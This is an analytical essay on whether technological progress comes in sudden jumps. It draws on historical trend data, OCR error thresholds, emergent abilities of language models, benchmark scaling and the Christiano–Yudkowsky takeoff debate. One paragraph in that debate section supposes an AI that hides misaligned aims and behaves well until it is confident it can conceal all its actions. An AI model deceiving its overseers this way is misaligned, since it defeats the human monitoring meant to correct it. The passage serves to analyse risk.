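At the end of the Second World War, a forecaster could have calculated how much more range rockets needed. According to AI Impacts' records, the German V-2 reached an altitude of 85 kilometres in 1942 and 174.6 kilometres in 1944. By the same simplified physics, a rocket that can rise 174.6 kilometres straight up can travel about 350 kilometres, twice as far, when launched at 45 degrees, with a ground speed of about 2,500 knots. The V-2 was therefore already almost nine times as fast as the aeroplane, but it needed about seven times the range.

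The date of the jump would have been much less certain than its size. If the V-2's altitude had kept doubling every two years, rockets would have had the range for the shortest crossing by about 1950, but the Soviet Union tested its missile in 1957. That trend is unreliable because it rests on two points from a wartime programme, and the Soviet missile had to fly much further than the shortest crossing. Still, the seven-year error is small compared with the five centuries implied by the record for ships and aeroplanes. The Soviet missile cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes.

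### Exceptional projects

Some jumps happened simply because somebody decided to build something much larger than anyone had wanted before. They needed no new principle and crossed no obvious threshold. The best example is the *Great Eastern*, a ship launched in 1858. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but the demand never appeared, and the ship lost money for years before it was sold as a cable-layer. Its first American voyage brought in 120,000 dollars of the 700,000 the company had expected.

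Technology played some part. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) suggests that iron hulls made larger ships possible, since the longest wooden warships of the period were too weak for their length. In 1860, the *Warrior*, one of the first two iron-hulled, armour-plated warships, was also a 77-year jump over earlier British warships. But the *Great Eastern* was almost four times as large as the *Warrior* by the same measure of cargo capacity. Iron helps explain how Brunel could build such a ship, but it is a weaker explanation of why he chose to.

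The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, seems to have had a similar origin. Its shells were small, its barrel wore out quickly, and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody had wanted one until the army looked for a way to frighten Parisians. The shells rose about 25 miles, which AI Impacts calculates was a jump of 227 years in the altitude reached by man-made objects. Grace gives the previous record as about one mile, but that can only apply to guns, because AI Impacts lists a balloon that rose more than four miles in 1803.

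Neither of these jumps followed from a technical trend, so a forecaster needed to know what particular people were planning. That was easy for the ship, which took years to build, and almost impossible for the weapon, which was secret. The George Washington Bridge between New York and New Jersey, whose main span was far longer than any before it, did not follow from a technical trend either. Its designer relied on an unconfirmed theory that long decks could be much less stiff than engineers had assumed. An engineer who read his plans would have known the span's length well before the bridge opened.

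Jumps of this kind may not permanently change the rate of progress. Over seven thousand years, the height of the tallest structures grew from 5 metres to 13. Egypt's Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres. Four taller pyramids followed within about a century, the last of them 146.5 metres high, and nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

### How AI Impacts searched for jumps

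The cases above all come from a list that AI Impacts compiled to estimate how common jumps are. Its researchers started with technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. They thought of some themselves, searched online for others and offered a bounty for suggestions in 2015. For each technology they chose one or more metrics, preferring those with historical data, and ended up with 38 trends in 21 subject areas.

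These records contained 88 discontinuities of at least ten years' progress, measured against linear or exponential trends. Ten events produced robust discontinuities of at least a century's progress.

| Year | Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---:|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
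| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | Non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| 1987 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

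Grace expects the data to contain many small errors. She would not be surprised if the list changed by one or two events after more research, but would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

### How common the jumps were

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one robust discontinuity of a century or more. The share is higher by subject area, since the ten events behind these discontinuities fall into 9 of the 21 areas, or 43 per cent. Twenty trends had at least one discontinuity if smaller and less certain ones are included.

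On average, a trend had a 0.1 per cent chance of a large robust discontinuity in any given year. At a constant rate, that would be about 1 per cent per decade and 10 per cent per century. Yet these discontinuities made up 14 per cent of all the progress in an average trend. Such rare jumps can account for so much progress because each one equals at least a hundred years of ordinary progress. If a trend had one jump in a thousand years of ordinary progress, the jump would add at least another hundred years' worth, or at least 9 per cent of the total.

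The yearly rate of discontinuities depends on how one averages. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then took the mean. Pooling the years of all the trends gives a rate of only about 0.02 per cent. The two figures differ because a few records cover thousands of years. For example, one jump in a 100-year record and one in a 10,000-year record give a mean rate of about 0.5 per cent, but a pooled rate of only 0.02 per cent. The mean is more useful for modern technologies, since ancient records have few data points and most discontinuities happened after 1800. Grace found no obvious increase in the rate within the modern period. Seven of the nine robust discontinuities since 1900 had happened by 1960.

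Jumps often came with a change in growth rate. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress had changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. If the two were unrelated, one would expect only about eight of the 15 to have had any discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Whoever decides where a curve changes slope is looking at the same points that produce the discontinuity, so the two judgements are not independent.

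A growth rate can also change without a large jump. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before the first jet-powered cars and by 164 miles per hour a year afterwards. The new records came so close together that none was more than ten years ahead of a straight line drawn through the record's whole history. After the invention of printing, the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43, but the jump in output at that date was not much larger than others in nearby centuries.

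### Famous advances that were not jumps

Penicillin transformed medicine, but AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in either US deaths from syphilis or the number of cases. Deaths did fall steeply in this period, though the fastest fall began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Doctors already had a drug that some called a "magic bullet", and penicillin may not have been much more effective among patients who completed treatment. Its main advantage was being far less unpleasant to take, so more patients would have finished the treatment. A metric that combined cure rates with suffering and expense might have shown a larger gain, but nobody has the data to plot it.

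AlexNet, a neural network that labelled photographs far more accurately than its rivals in the 2012 ImageNet contest, was only a few years ahead of trend. But the contest started in 2010, so the trend is based on two years of earlier results, too few to show whether AlexNet was a sudden jump.

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, was an estimated 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend in how much cotton one person could clean in a day. Grace does not consider this a clear departure from the trend, because the records are poor and two obscure earlier machines seem to have made much larger gains. American cotton production also grew just as fast before Whitney's invention as after it.

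These cases show that an advance's fame is a weak guide to whether it was a jump. But they are weak evidence that progress was gradual in every respect, because AI Impacts tried only a few metrics for each.

### Features and main purposes

AI Impacts found far more discontinuities in some kinds of metric than in others. It distinguishes features from measures of performance. Features, such as the size of a ship, are desirable but not the main purpose of a product. Measures of performance, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, come close to that purpose.

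| Kind of metric | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Trends with at least one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 81% |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

The 22 trends that were not product features averaged 0.7 discontinuities each. A plausible reason for the difference is that designers trade features against one another. They can build a huge ship by sacrificing profit, or a gun that fires very high by sacrificing accuracy. Improving what customers mainly pay for is harder, because many competitors have already tried. By this classification, the character error rate of an OCR program is a measure of performance, though six trends are too few to support much confidence about that category.

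The figure of 4.6 exaggerates the difference, because the same object often counts several times. AI Impacts tracked four overlapping records for the height of structures and buildings, each with between five and eight discontinuities. Two measures of the size of British warships added 17 more. These six trends account for at least 37 of the 88 discontinuities. Such repetition has less effect on the share of trends with at least one discontinuity, which is still higher for product features (81 per cent) than for all other trends (32 per cent).

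### How the choice of curve changes the count

AI Impacts modelled the cargo capacity of British warships as growing in a straight line until 1804 and exponentially afterwards. The hyperbola that fits the records better is

capacity = [c × (1869 − year)]^(−1/3),

where c is a constant. Capacity on this curve grows without limit as 1869 approaches. Each doubling requires the remaining time to shrink by a factor of eight, so growth keeps accelerating. Measured against the hyperbola, none of the 17 discontinuities in warships reaches ten years.

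The *Great Eastern* had about six times the capacity of the largest earlier warship. A forecaster using the exponential trend would have expected such a ship around the year 2274. A forecaster using the hyperbola, which ends in 1869, would have expected it less than a month before that end, because an increase of that size divides the 11 years remaining in 1858 by more than 200. Measured against the hyperbola, no ship launched in 1858 could have been more than 11 years early, however large it was.

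Later history supports neither forecast. Nobody built a longer ship until 1899 or one of greater gross tonnage until 1901, so the *Great Eastern* was 41 to 43 years ahead of its successors. The hyperbola fitted the past well but failed within about a decade, while the exponential curve was wrong by centuries in the other direction. Judged by how long others took to catch up, the ship was still a jump, but a moderate one. Taking it off the list of large robust jumps would remove at most two of the study's twelve trends and lower the figure of 32 per cent to 26.

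*Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent study by Nuño Sempere, also finds a jump of about 40 years in ship length. Length rose proportionally less than weight, because a ship with the same proportions that is not quite twice as long has about six times the volume. Sempere also measured the time needed to travel around the world, both in days and on a logarithmic scale.

| Year | Advance | Years ahead, measured in days | Years ahead, logarithmic scale |
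|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1586 | Later expeditions | 203 | 240 |
| 1870 | Liners and trains | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931 | Aeroplanes | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin's spacecraft | 1 | 27.5 |

Gagarin's flight cut the record to about one-eighteenth of its previous value. Measured in days, this hardly counts as a jump, because earlier aircraft had been cutting the record by about six hours a year and only 31 hours were left to cut. Extending that linear trend would soon have predicted negative journey times, so the logarithmic figure is more sensible here. The jump of 1870 is enormous on either scale, although Sempere warns that the data before that date are poor.

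### How the choice of trends changes the count

AI Impacts looked for jumps where it expected to find them, so it describes its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Sempere likewise notes that somebody suggested the *Great Eastern* to him because it was surprising. Collecting cases this way is useful for studying what causes jumps, but it is a poor way to estimate how often they occur.

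AI Impacts could have missed some jumps because it examined many trends over only part of their history. Sparse early records can cause the opposite error by making a series of small improvements look like one large one. Grace says the search made her think jumps are more common than she had believed, partly because the researchers found many in trends where they had not been looking for them. But those trends came from the same hand-picked subjects.

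A less selective sample gives a somewhat lower figure. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, read the Wikipedia histories of 50 technologies and noted whether each plausibly contained a discontinuity. Between 4 and 12 of them (8 to 24 per cent) seemed to have had a big one. The range is wide because he judged by eye, without a common metric. For example, he counts the Wright brothers as a big discontinuity in aviation, but AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years in flight speed records between 1903 and 1976, in 1956. Together, the two studies suggest that large jumps are probably neither unheard of nor typical, but they can't give a precise rate for a technology chosen at random.

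### Steps in ordinary products

Progress can also be uneven without any historic jump. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) studied 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies used in lighting, printers, monitors, computer storage, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, such as the most light per watt from any lamp. This typically stays flat for several years and then rises when someone launches a better product. Their model, Step And Wait, predicts how large the next rise will be and when it will happen.

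| Technology | Typical step | Average wait |
|---|---:|---:|
| Incandescent lamps | × 1.1 | 19.7 years |
| Gas-discharge lamps | × 1.3 | 14.0 years |
| LEDs | × 1.4 | 3.6 years |
| Magnetic storage | × 1.4 | 1.3 years |
| Optical storage | × 3.6 | 10.8 years |
| Fibre optics | × 8.9 | 1.9 years |

To test Step And Wait, Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of data for each technology. The model had a median error of 0.20 on their scale, compared with 0.45 for an exponential curve and 0.24 for assuming no change. When they added information such as the number of competing technologies, the errors fell to 0.13 for Step And Wait and 0.30 for the exponential curve.

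These results look less favourable to smooth extrapolation than Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts do. The metric may partly explain this, because the performance of the best product changes only when a better one goes on sale, whereas a typical price reflects small changes by many producers. Sood and colleagues also tested only five years ahead, and some technologies would not be due for a step in that time. Their model assumes that nothing improves between steps, although they acknowledge that their data may miss minor improvements.

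They found that technologies with more competitors improved in smaller steps after longer waits. This somewhat supports the idea that jumps are less likely when many people are already trying to improve a technology, but the longer waits mean that competition did not make progress faster. Newer technologies had larger steps and shorter waits than older ones.

Sood and colleagues count any improvement, however small, as a step, so their steps are not discontinuities. If the logarithm of a technology's performance rises by J after each wait of T years, its long-run growth rate is J/T, and a step of the usual size after the usual wait lies exactly on the trend. An LED step, for instance, adds 0.34 to the logarithm every 3.6 years, or about 9 per cent a year. To be ten years ahead of trend, a new LED arriving on the usual schedule would have to be about 3.6 times as efficient as the last one,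 instead of the usual 1.4.

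## When a smooth measure hides a sudden change

Whether progress looks steady or sudden can depend on what people measure. If an OCR program's error rate falls by the same percentage every year, the program can go from almost never producing a perfect page to producing one more than half the time in ten years. People have long argued about a similar effect in AI models, whose average error can fall smoothly while particular abilities seem to appear suddenly.

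### Pages without a mistake

Suppose a page has 2,000 characters and a program misreads each one with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that the whole page is correct is

P = (1 − q)^2000 ≈ exp(−2000q).

| Character accuracy | Average errors per page | Pages without errors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 20 | about 2 in a billion |
| 99.9% | 2 | 14% |
| 99.99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.999% | 0.02 | 98% |

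Each row has a tenth as many errors as the row above, so the rows are evenly spaced on a logarithmic chart. But the share of perfect pages rises by 14 percentage points in the first step, 68 in the second and 16 in the third.

If errors fall by 22 per cent a year, roughly the rate on printed lines between 2013 and 2020, a tenfold reduction takes a little over nine years. A program that starts at 99 per cent accuracy gets 0.3 per cent of pages perfect after five years, 19 per cent after ten, 62 per cent after fifteen and 87 per cent after twenty. Someone who counted only perfect pages would see almost no progress for five years and might conclude that the research had failed, even though the later rise could be calculated in advance from the error rate.

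A longer document delays the rise without making it steeper. A 300-page book needs an error rate 300 times lower than a single page does to have the same chance of being perfect. If the error rate falls by 22 per cent a year, the book's chance follows the same curve about 23 years later.

Real errors cluster, which leaves more pages clean than the formula predicts. Free Government Information, a website about access to government documents, reports a check of 256,416 scanned volumes in HathiTrust, a digital library. Researchers compared the text with a dictionary and found an average of 156 errors per volume, or about 0.6 per page. Only 11 per cent of pages contained an error, compared with the 44 per cent or so expected if errors were independent. Yet 84.9 per cent of volumes contained at least one, so only 15 per cent of volumes were error-free even though 89 per cent of pages were. The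 true figures are probably worse, because a dictionary check misses any error that produces a real word.

### When correcting becomes cheaper than retyping

Most people who use OCR can accept a few mistakes if fixing them takes less work than typing the page. Byrne (1999), in *Top-notch accuracy makes OCR software package a must-have*, recalls that retyping was often easier with early programs.

Alkula and Pieskä (1994), in *Optical character recognition in microfilmed newspaper library collections*, cite figures from Saffady that compare correcting OCR output with retyping the page. At 90 per cent accuracy, a page of 2,000 characters has 200 errors. At five seconds each, correcting them takes about 17 minutes, while a professional typist can type the whole page in less than 12.

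The same figures imply a break-even point. If a typist needs T seconds for a page of N characters, and a proofreader needs R seconds to read it and s seconds to fix each error, correction is cheaper when

q < (T − R) / (sN).

If T is 720 seconds, s is 5 and reading takes no separate time, OCR saves time only when the error rate is below 7.2 per cent, or accuracy is above about 93 per cent. But Hartley and Crumpton, in *Quality of OCR for Degraded Text Images*, point out that an operator must read every word in both the original and the machine's version. If that took four minutes a page, the threshold would be about 95 per cent. They also note that hardly anyone had studied what error rate was acceptable, so these thresholds are rough.

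A typing office that always chose the cheaper method would use OCR for none of its pages just below the accuracy threshold and for all of them just above it. The time saved would rise much more gradually, by Saffady's figures from almost nothing at 93 per cent accuracy to about 5 minutes a page at 96 per cent and about 10 minutes at 99 per cent. The number of OCR users could therefore jump in a year when the economic benefit barely changed.

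Differences between documents also make the change more gradual. According to KMWorld's *The business uses of OCR*, law firms adopted the technology early and enthusiastically because many of their papers were clean and simply laid out. The article also describes a product that ran five or six OCR programs on each page and compared the results. Demanding users reported that it cut errors by up to half, which, according to the article, often decided whether a project went ahead. At a reduction of 22 per cent a year, errors would halve in about three years, so ordinary progress over that time could take a particular project from not worth doing to clearly worth doing.

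Retyping old books was still cheaper than correcting OCR output long after the reverse had become true for office documents. The Text Creation Partnership, which produces electronic editions of early printed books, explains in *The results of keying instead of OCR* why it pays people to type them. At least two people transcribe each page, and the project compares their versions. The resulting accuracy is 99.995 per cent, or one error in ten pages of 2,000 characters, and the project found this method cheaper than correcting poor OCR. By Saffady's figures, retyping would also be cheaper than correcting Calamari's output on two fifteenth-century books, where its error rate was about 10 per cent.

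The change can feel sudden to a user even when accuracy has improved slowly for years. MIT Technology Review's *The Paper Killer* gives a first-hand example. Its writer had always dismissed claims of 99 per cent accuracy, because that meant roughly one error on every line. Then a scanning program offered to name a file after the headline on the scanned page, and the writer realised that the software had read it.

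### Searching imperfect text

For a library that only wants to make its newspapers searchable, the threshold is different and depends on more than the OCR program. Alkula and Pieskä concluded in 1994 that automatic indexing was not feasible below 98 per cent character accuracy, because a search for a word would not match a misspelled version of it.

Fifteen years later, Tanner, Muñoz and Ros (2009), in *Measuring Mass Text Digitization Quality and Usefulness*, examined the British Library's nineteenth-century newspapers, whose digitized text was far below that level. They compared the machine's text with samples that people had typed twice. The program got 83.6 per cent of characters and 78 per cent of words right. If character errors had been independent, only about 41 per cent of five-letter words would have been correct. The samples came from the clearest parts of each page, so accuracy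 across the whole collection was probably lower.

In their experience, a search engine that accepts near matches can still reach an accuracy above 95 per cent when at least 80 per cent of words are correct. Below 80 per cent, search gets worse steeply. One reason it works so well above that level is repetition. In the British Library's newspapers, the program read 68.4 per cent of significant words correctly, leaving out common words such as "the". If a name appears three times in an article and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one correct reading is

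1 − (1 − 0.684)³ ≈ 97 per cent.

A collection of older newspapers, from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, had a character accuracy of 75.6 per cent, only 8 points lower, but just 48.4 per cent of its significant words were right. This was partly because the long "s" looks much like an "f".

The 98 per cent requirement applied to software that needed exact matches. Search engines that tolerate misspellings work with much less accurate text, so a library's scans could become searchable without any improvement in OCR. A forecaster who knew the exact trend in OCR errors but ignored progress in search would have got the date wrong.

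### What a language model's average error leaves out

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts on average, and perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. Both have improved fairly smoothly as developers have used larger models and more data. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was only one or two years ahead of the earlier trend. Yet many researchers were startled that it could do new tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions.

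The writer Gwern Branwen objected in 2021 that such a chart leaves out what people want to know. A forecaster could extend the line for loss but couldn't tell from it why a model with a loss of 0.8 bits per character should be useful when one with 0.9 was mostly useless. In Gwern's view, the overall curve is smooth because it averages hundreds or thousands of S-shaped curves, each for a different skill.

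Suppose a test has 1,000 questions that each need a different skill, and a model gains 100 of those skills a year, each one overnight. Its total score rises steadily by ten percentage points a year. This trend predicts next year's total very well, but not which skills the model will gain next.

Gwern's critics had some evidence. When Google tested a chatbot, people rated its replies for sense and specificity, and the ratings rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. One critic was also suspicious that the smooth quantities were always easy to measure while the jumpy ones were always hard to measure. Gwern accepted that trends are more meaningful in chess and Go, where ratings measure what people care about, which is winning.

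### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected many cases in which small models did no better than chance on a task and larger ones suddenly did much better. GPT-3's score on simple arithmetic stayed near zero across several model sizes, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it.

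Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the apparent jump in a model's ability. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement became smooth. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

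Their explanation uses essentially the same calculation as the one for perfect pages. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, the share of correct answers rises from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent.

Both sides were partly right. Partial credit can reveal steady progress that an all-or-nothing score hides, which helps forecasters. But a shopkeeper cannot use a total with one wrong digit, so the all-or-nothing score may still be the one that matters. Wei and colleagues had themselves suggested that scoring might explain some of their cases.

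A forecaster who relies on a smooth score needs a way to calculate the useful score from it. There is a formula for perfect pages, but it is unreliable because errors cluster. For language models, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found that scores on particular tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes in the set-up, such as the data used to measure loss, could change the pattern completely. Loss is therefore a usable guide to some tasks, but a forecaster needs to check each one separately.

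### A steady index and a steep benchmark

Combining many tests gives a smoother picture of progress than any one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. They assumed that each score follows an S-curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(C − D)]).

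C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If capability rises in equal steps, so that α(C − D) goes from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4, the score rises from 2 per cent to 12, 50, 88 and 98 per cent.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The method doesn't force this trend to be straight, because the fit uses no dates, but it does assume that one number can describe a model's abilities. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves explained 81 per cent of the variation on average. Claude models did better than the curve predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A company could therefore make a large advance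 in one skill that hardly showed in the single number.

Epoch AI uses the same method, with a different scale, for its Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rose from 150 in August 2025, for GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra, close to the usual rise of about 15 points a year. Over part of the same period, scores rose sharply on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult benchmark in which a model has to work out what to do in unfamiliar game-like environments. People can solve all of these environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was 0.5 per cent in March 2026, 30.2 per cent in July and 62.7 per cent in September.

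The S-curve makes this rise look much steadier. Rearranging the formula gives

log[score / (1 − score)] = α(C − D),

which should rise in a straight line if capability does. For ARC-AGI-3 it was about −5.3 in March, −0.8 in July and 0.5 in September, a gain of roughly one unit a month in both periods. The jump from 0.5 to 30 per cent was no faster on this scale than the later one from 30 to 63.

That regularity was of little use to a forecaster in March, because estimating α requires two scores and nobody could learn much from a score of 0.5 per cent. Ho and colleagues warn that difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are especially uncertain, and probably too high, because most models still score near zero on them. Three scores are also very few for testing a curve with two adjustable numbers.

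General capability may not explain the whole rise. If capability kept growing by 0.55 units a year, α would have to be more than 20 for ARC-AGI-3, compared with 1 for WinoGrande, an older language test that Ho and colleagues use as their reference. A benchmark can be that steep if its tasks are all about equally hard, but developers may also have improved this skill much faster than others.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. The September result comes from the software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare companies. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with other software, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. On the logarithmic scale, the difference between the two scores is larger than the whole rise since March. Nobody could have predicted either score from the index's trend without information about the software.

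### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI risk researchers, disagree about whether smooth progress in AI leads to smooth effects on the world. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that very powerful AI will transform the economy before extremely powerful AI arrives. He put this in measurable terms by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period (growth of about 19 per cent a year) before it first doubles in a single year.

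His main argument is that when many people want a machine to do some job, somebody will build and sell a slightly worse version first, because it is usually easier to build and almost as useful. The OCR figures fit this reasoning quite well. Offices may switch from typing to scanning all at once, but the first programs worth using save very little time.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay at length in writing. Yudkowsky accepts that there will always be an earlier system that was nearly as advanced, but denies that it must have had nearly as much effect. The first nuclear reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did so, but it was not yet producing most of a reactor's useful power. The Wright brothers' earlier machines did not fly at a fifth of the speed of their successful one. AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI methods but still broke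 the trend in Go.

AlphaGo is weaker support for Yudkowsky than it looks, because DeepMind also brought far more people and computing power to Go than anyone before it. Christiano's argument applies best to fields where many well-funded groups are already competing, which limits its scope. Investors do not always see an opportunity in time, and Yudkowsky asks where to find an earlier company with 95 per cent of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value.

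Christiano and Yudkowsky also draw different lessons from evolution. Human brains are similar to those of chimpanzees, but only humans build reactors and spacecraft. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for these abilities, whereas AI companies are trying to make their products useful. He argues that qualities nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly, while those people work on tend to change gradually. AI Impacts' finding that product features jumped more often than measures of performance gives this some support. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still shows that a small change in design can add a very wide range of abilities. That makes such a leap possible for AI, but researchers may not come across one before weaker systems have spread through the economy.

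Yudkowsky also expects obstacles outside the technology to hide progress. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day has little effect if testing and approval take most of the time. Self-driving cars need permission to use the roads. He thinks the economy could keep growing at an ordinary rate until an AI became able to get around these obstacles, and he expects the result to be sudden and fatal to humanity.

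An AI's own choices could create another threshold. Suppose an AI has aims its developers would reject and can hide 95 per cent of what it does. It has good reason to behave well, because the developers would probably notice the other 5 per cent. Once it is confident that it can hide everything, it has reason to act on those aims. Its behaviour would then change suddenly, even though its ability to hide its actions may have improved smoothly, and its earlier good behaviour would have given no warning.

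### Evidence that would favour each view

Ordinary economic growth does little to settle the dispute for now, because Yudkowsky expects it to continue until very late and Christiano expects it to continue until AI can do much more of the world's work. Several years of growth far above the historical rate, driven by AI still well short of superhuman, would be strong evidence for Christiano. If AI could do most intellectual work and output still grew at 3 per cent a year, Christiano's forecast would look much worse.

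Evidence could come sooner from predictions about narrower measures. Christiano offered to forecast benchmark scores and the money people pay for AI's work, and said Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought those were wrong. Yudkowsky argued that the important milestones are hard to define beforehand, and challenged Christiano to predict the headlines of the next five years. Another participant then asked Yudkowsky to name something measurable that would jump. Yudkowsky's difficulty is understandable, but his view is hard to test if jumps can be identified only after they happen. Christiano's view is also hard to test if he chooses the smooth measures afterwards, since some quantity will usually turn out to have changed smoothly.

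The strongest evidence for Yudkowsky's view would be a model that did valuable work its predecessor could not do at all, even though the two scored similarly on the smooth measures. To rule out Schaeffer's explanation, the predecessor would also have to score near zero when given credit for partly correct work. Christiano's view would gain support from forecasts, recorded in advance, that correctly predicted what customers would pay for new models or how many hours of work the models would save. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence for either view, because the test does not measure economic value and the straight line comes from scores that were already known. A laboratory could test Gwern's objection more directly by predicting, before it trained a model, the loss at which a particular skill would appear.

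## How to judge which kind of trend one faces

A forecaster has to decide how far to trust a trend before knowing how it will turn out. The accuracy of past forecasts gives some idea of where people have judged this well, and a trend's data and circumstances offer further clues.

### The record of past forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (remarkable and fulfilled) to 5 (baffling). The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the general use of computers in business, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

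*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines forecasts of ground-warfare technology for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. They counted a technology as existing if any country had it as a fully tested system, a product on sale or an experimental unit in service.

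*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter rule for dates. The event had to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded only if the event came between 1997 and 2003. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts at least ten years ahead, many of them about population, energy or the economy.

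| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Average rating of 2 or better | about 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | about 300 | Close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | Close to the predicted year | 35% |

Differences in scoring rules account for some of the spread. If someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist by 2020, and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as a success, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure.

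Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected nearly all of the innovations to arrive, but only about half did. He allows that they may have meant something weaker, and that some forecasts were too vague for the judges to agree on.

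Forecast accuracy varied a great deal between fields. About 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were accurate, but less than half were in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's study, the average accuracy score was 0.87 for sensing, command and electronic warfare and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

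Albright's explanation is that computers and communication equipment were already visibly getting better and cheaper by 1967, and continued to. But other fields had been advancing quickly too. Kay argues in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone who projected the pace of progress in materials, transport and medicines forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the exception. A forecaster in 1967 therefore could not have singled out computing by its fast progress alone. The fields that scored best in these studies all depend on electronics, so the studies may largely reflect a single, unusually long trend.

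Extrapolation did better than expert opinion when forecasts had to get the date right. In Mullins's sample, 48 per cent of forecasts from numerical trends succeeded, compared with 16 per cent of those from experts. The comparison is rough, because almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report and the success of the numerical forecasts varied widely by document, from 20 per cent in one on agriculture to 68 per cent in one on space. Fye and colleagues found that experts' predictions were the most likely to come true eventually, while numerical methods were best at predicting when.

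Extending a trend does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Luu, who graded several futurists, scored Ray Kurzweil's predictions at 7 per cent and says he assumes that exponential progress must continue. Predicting no change is no safer. In Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), such forecasts did about as well as forecasts of change, and technical expertise made little difference.

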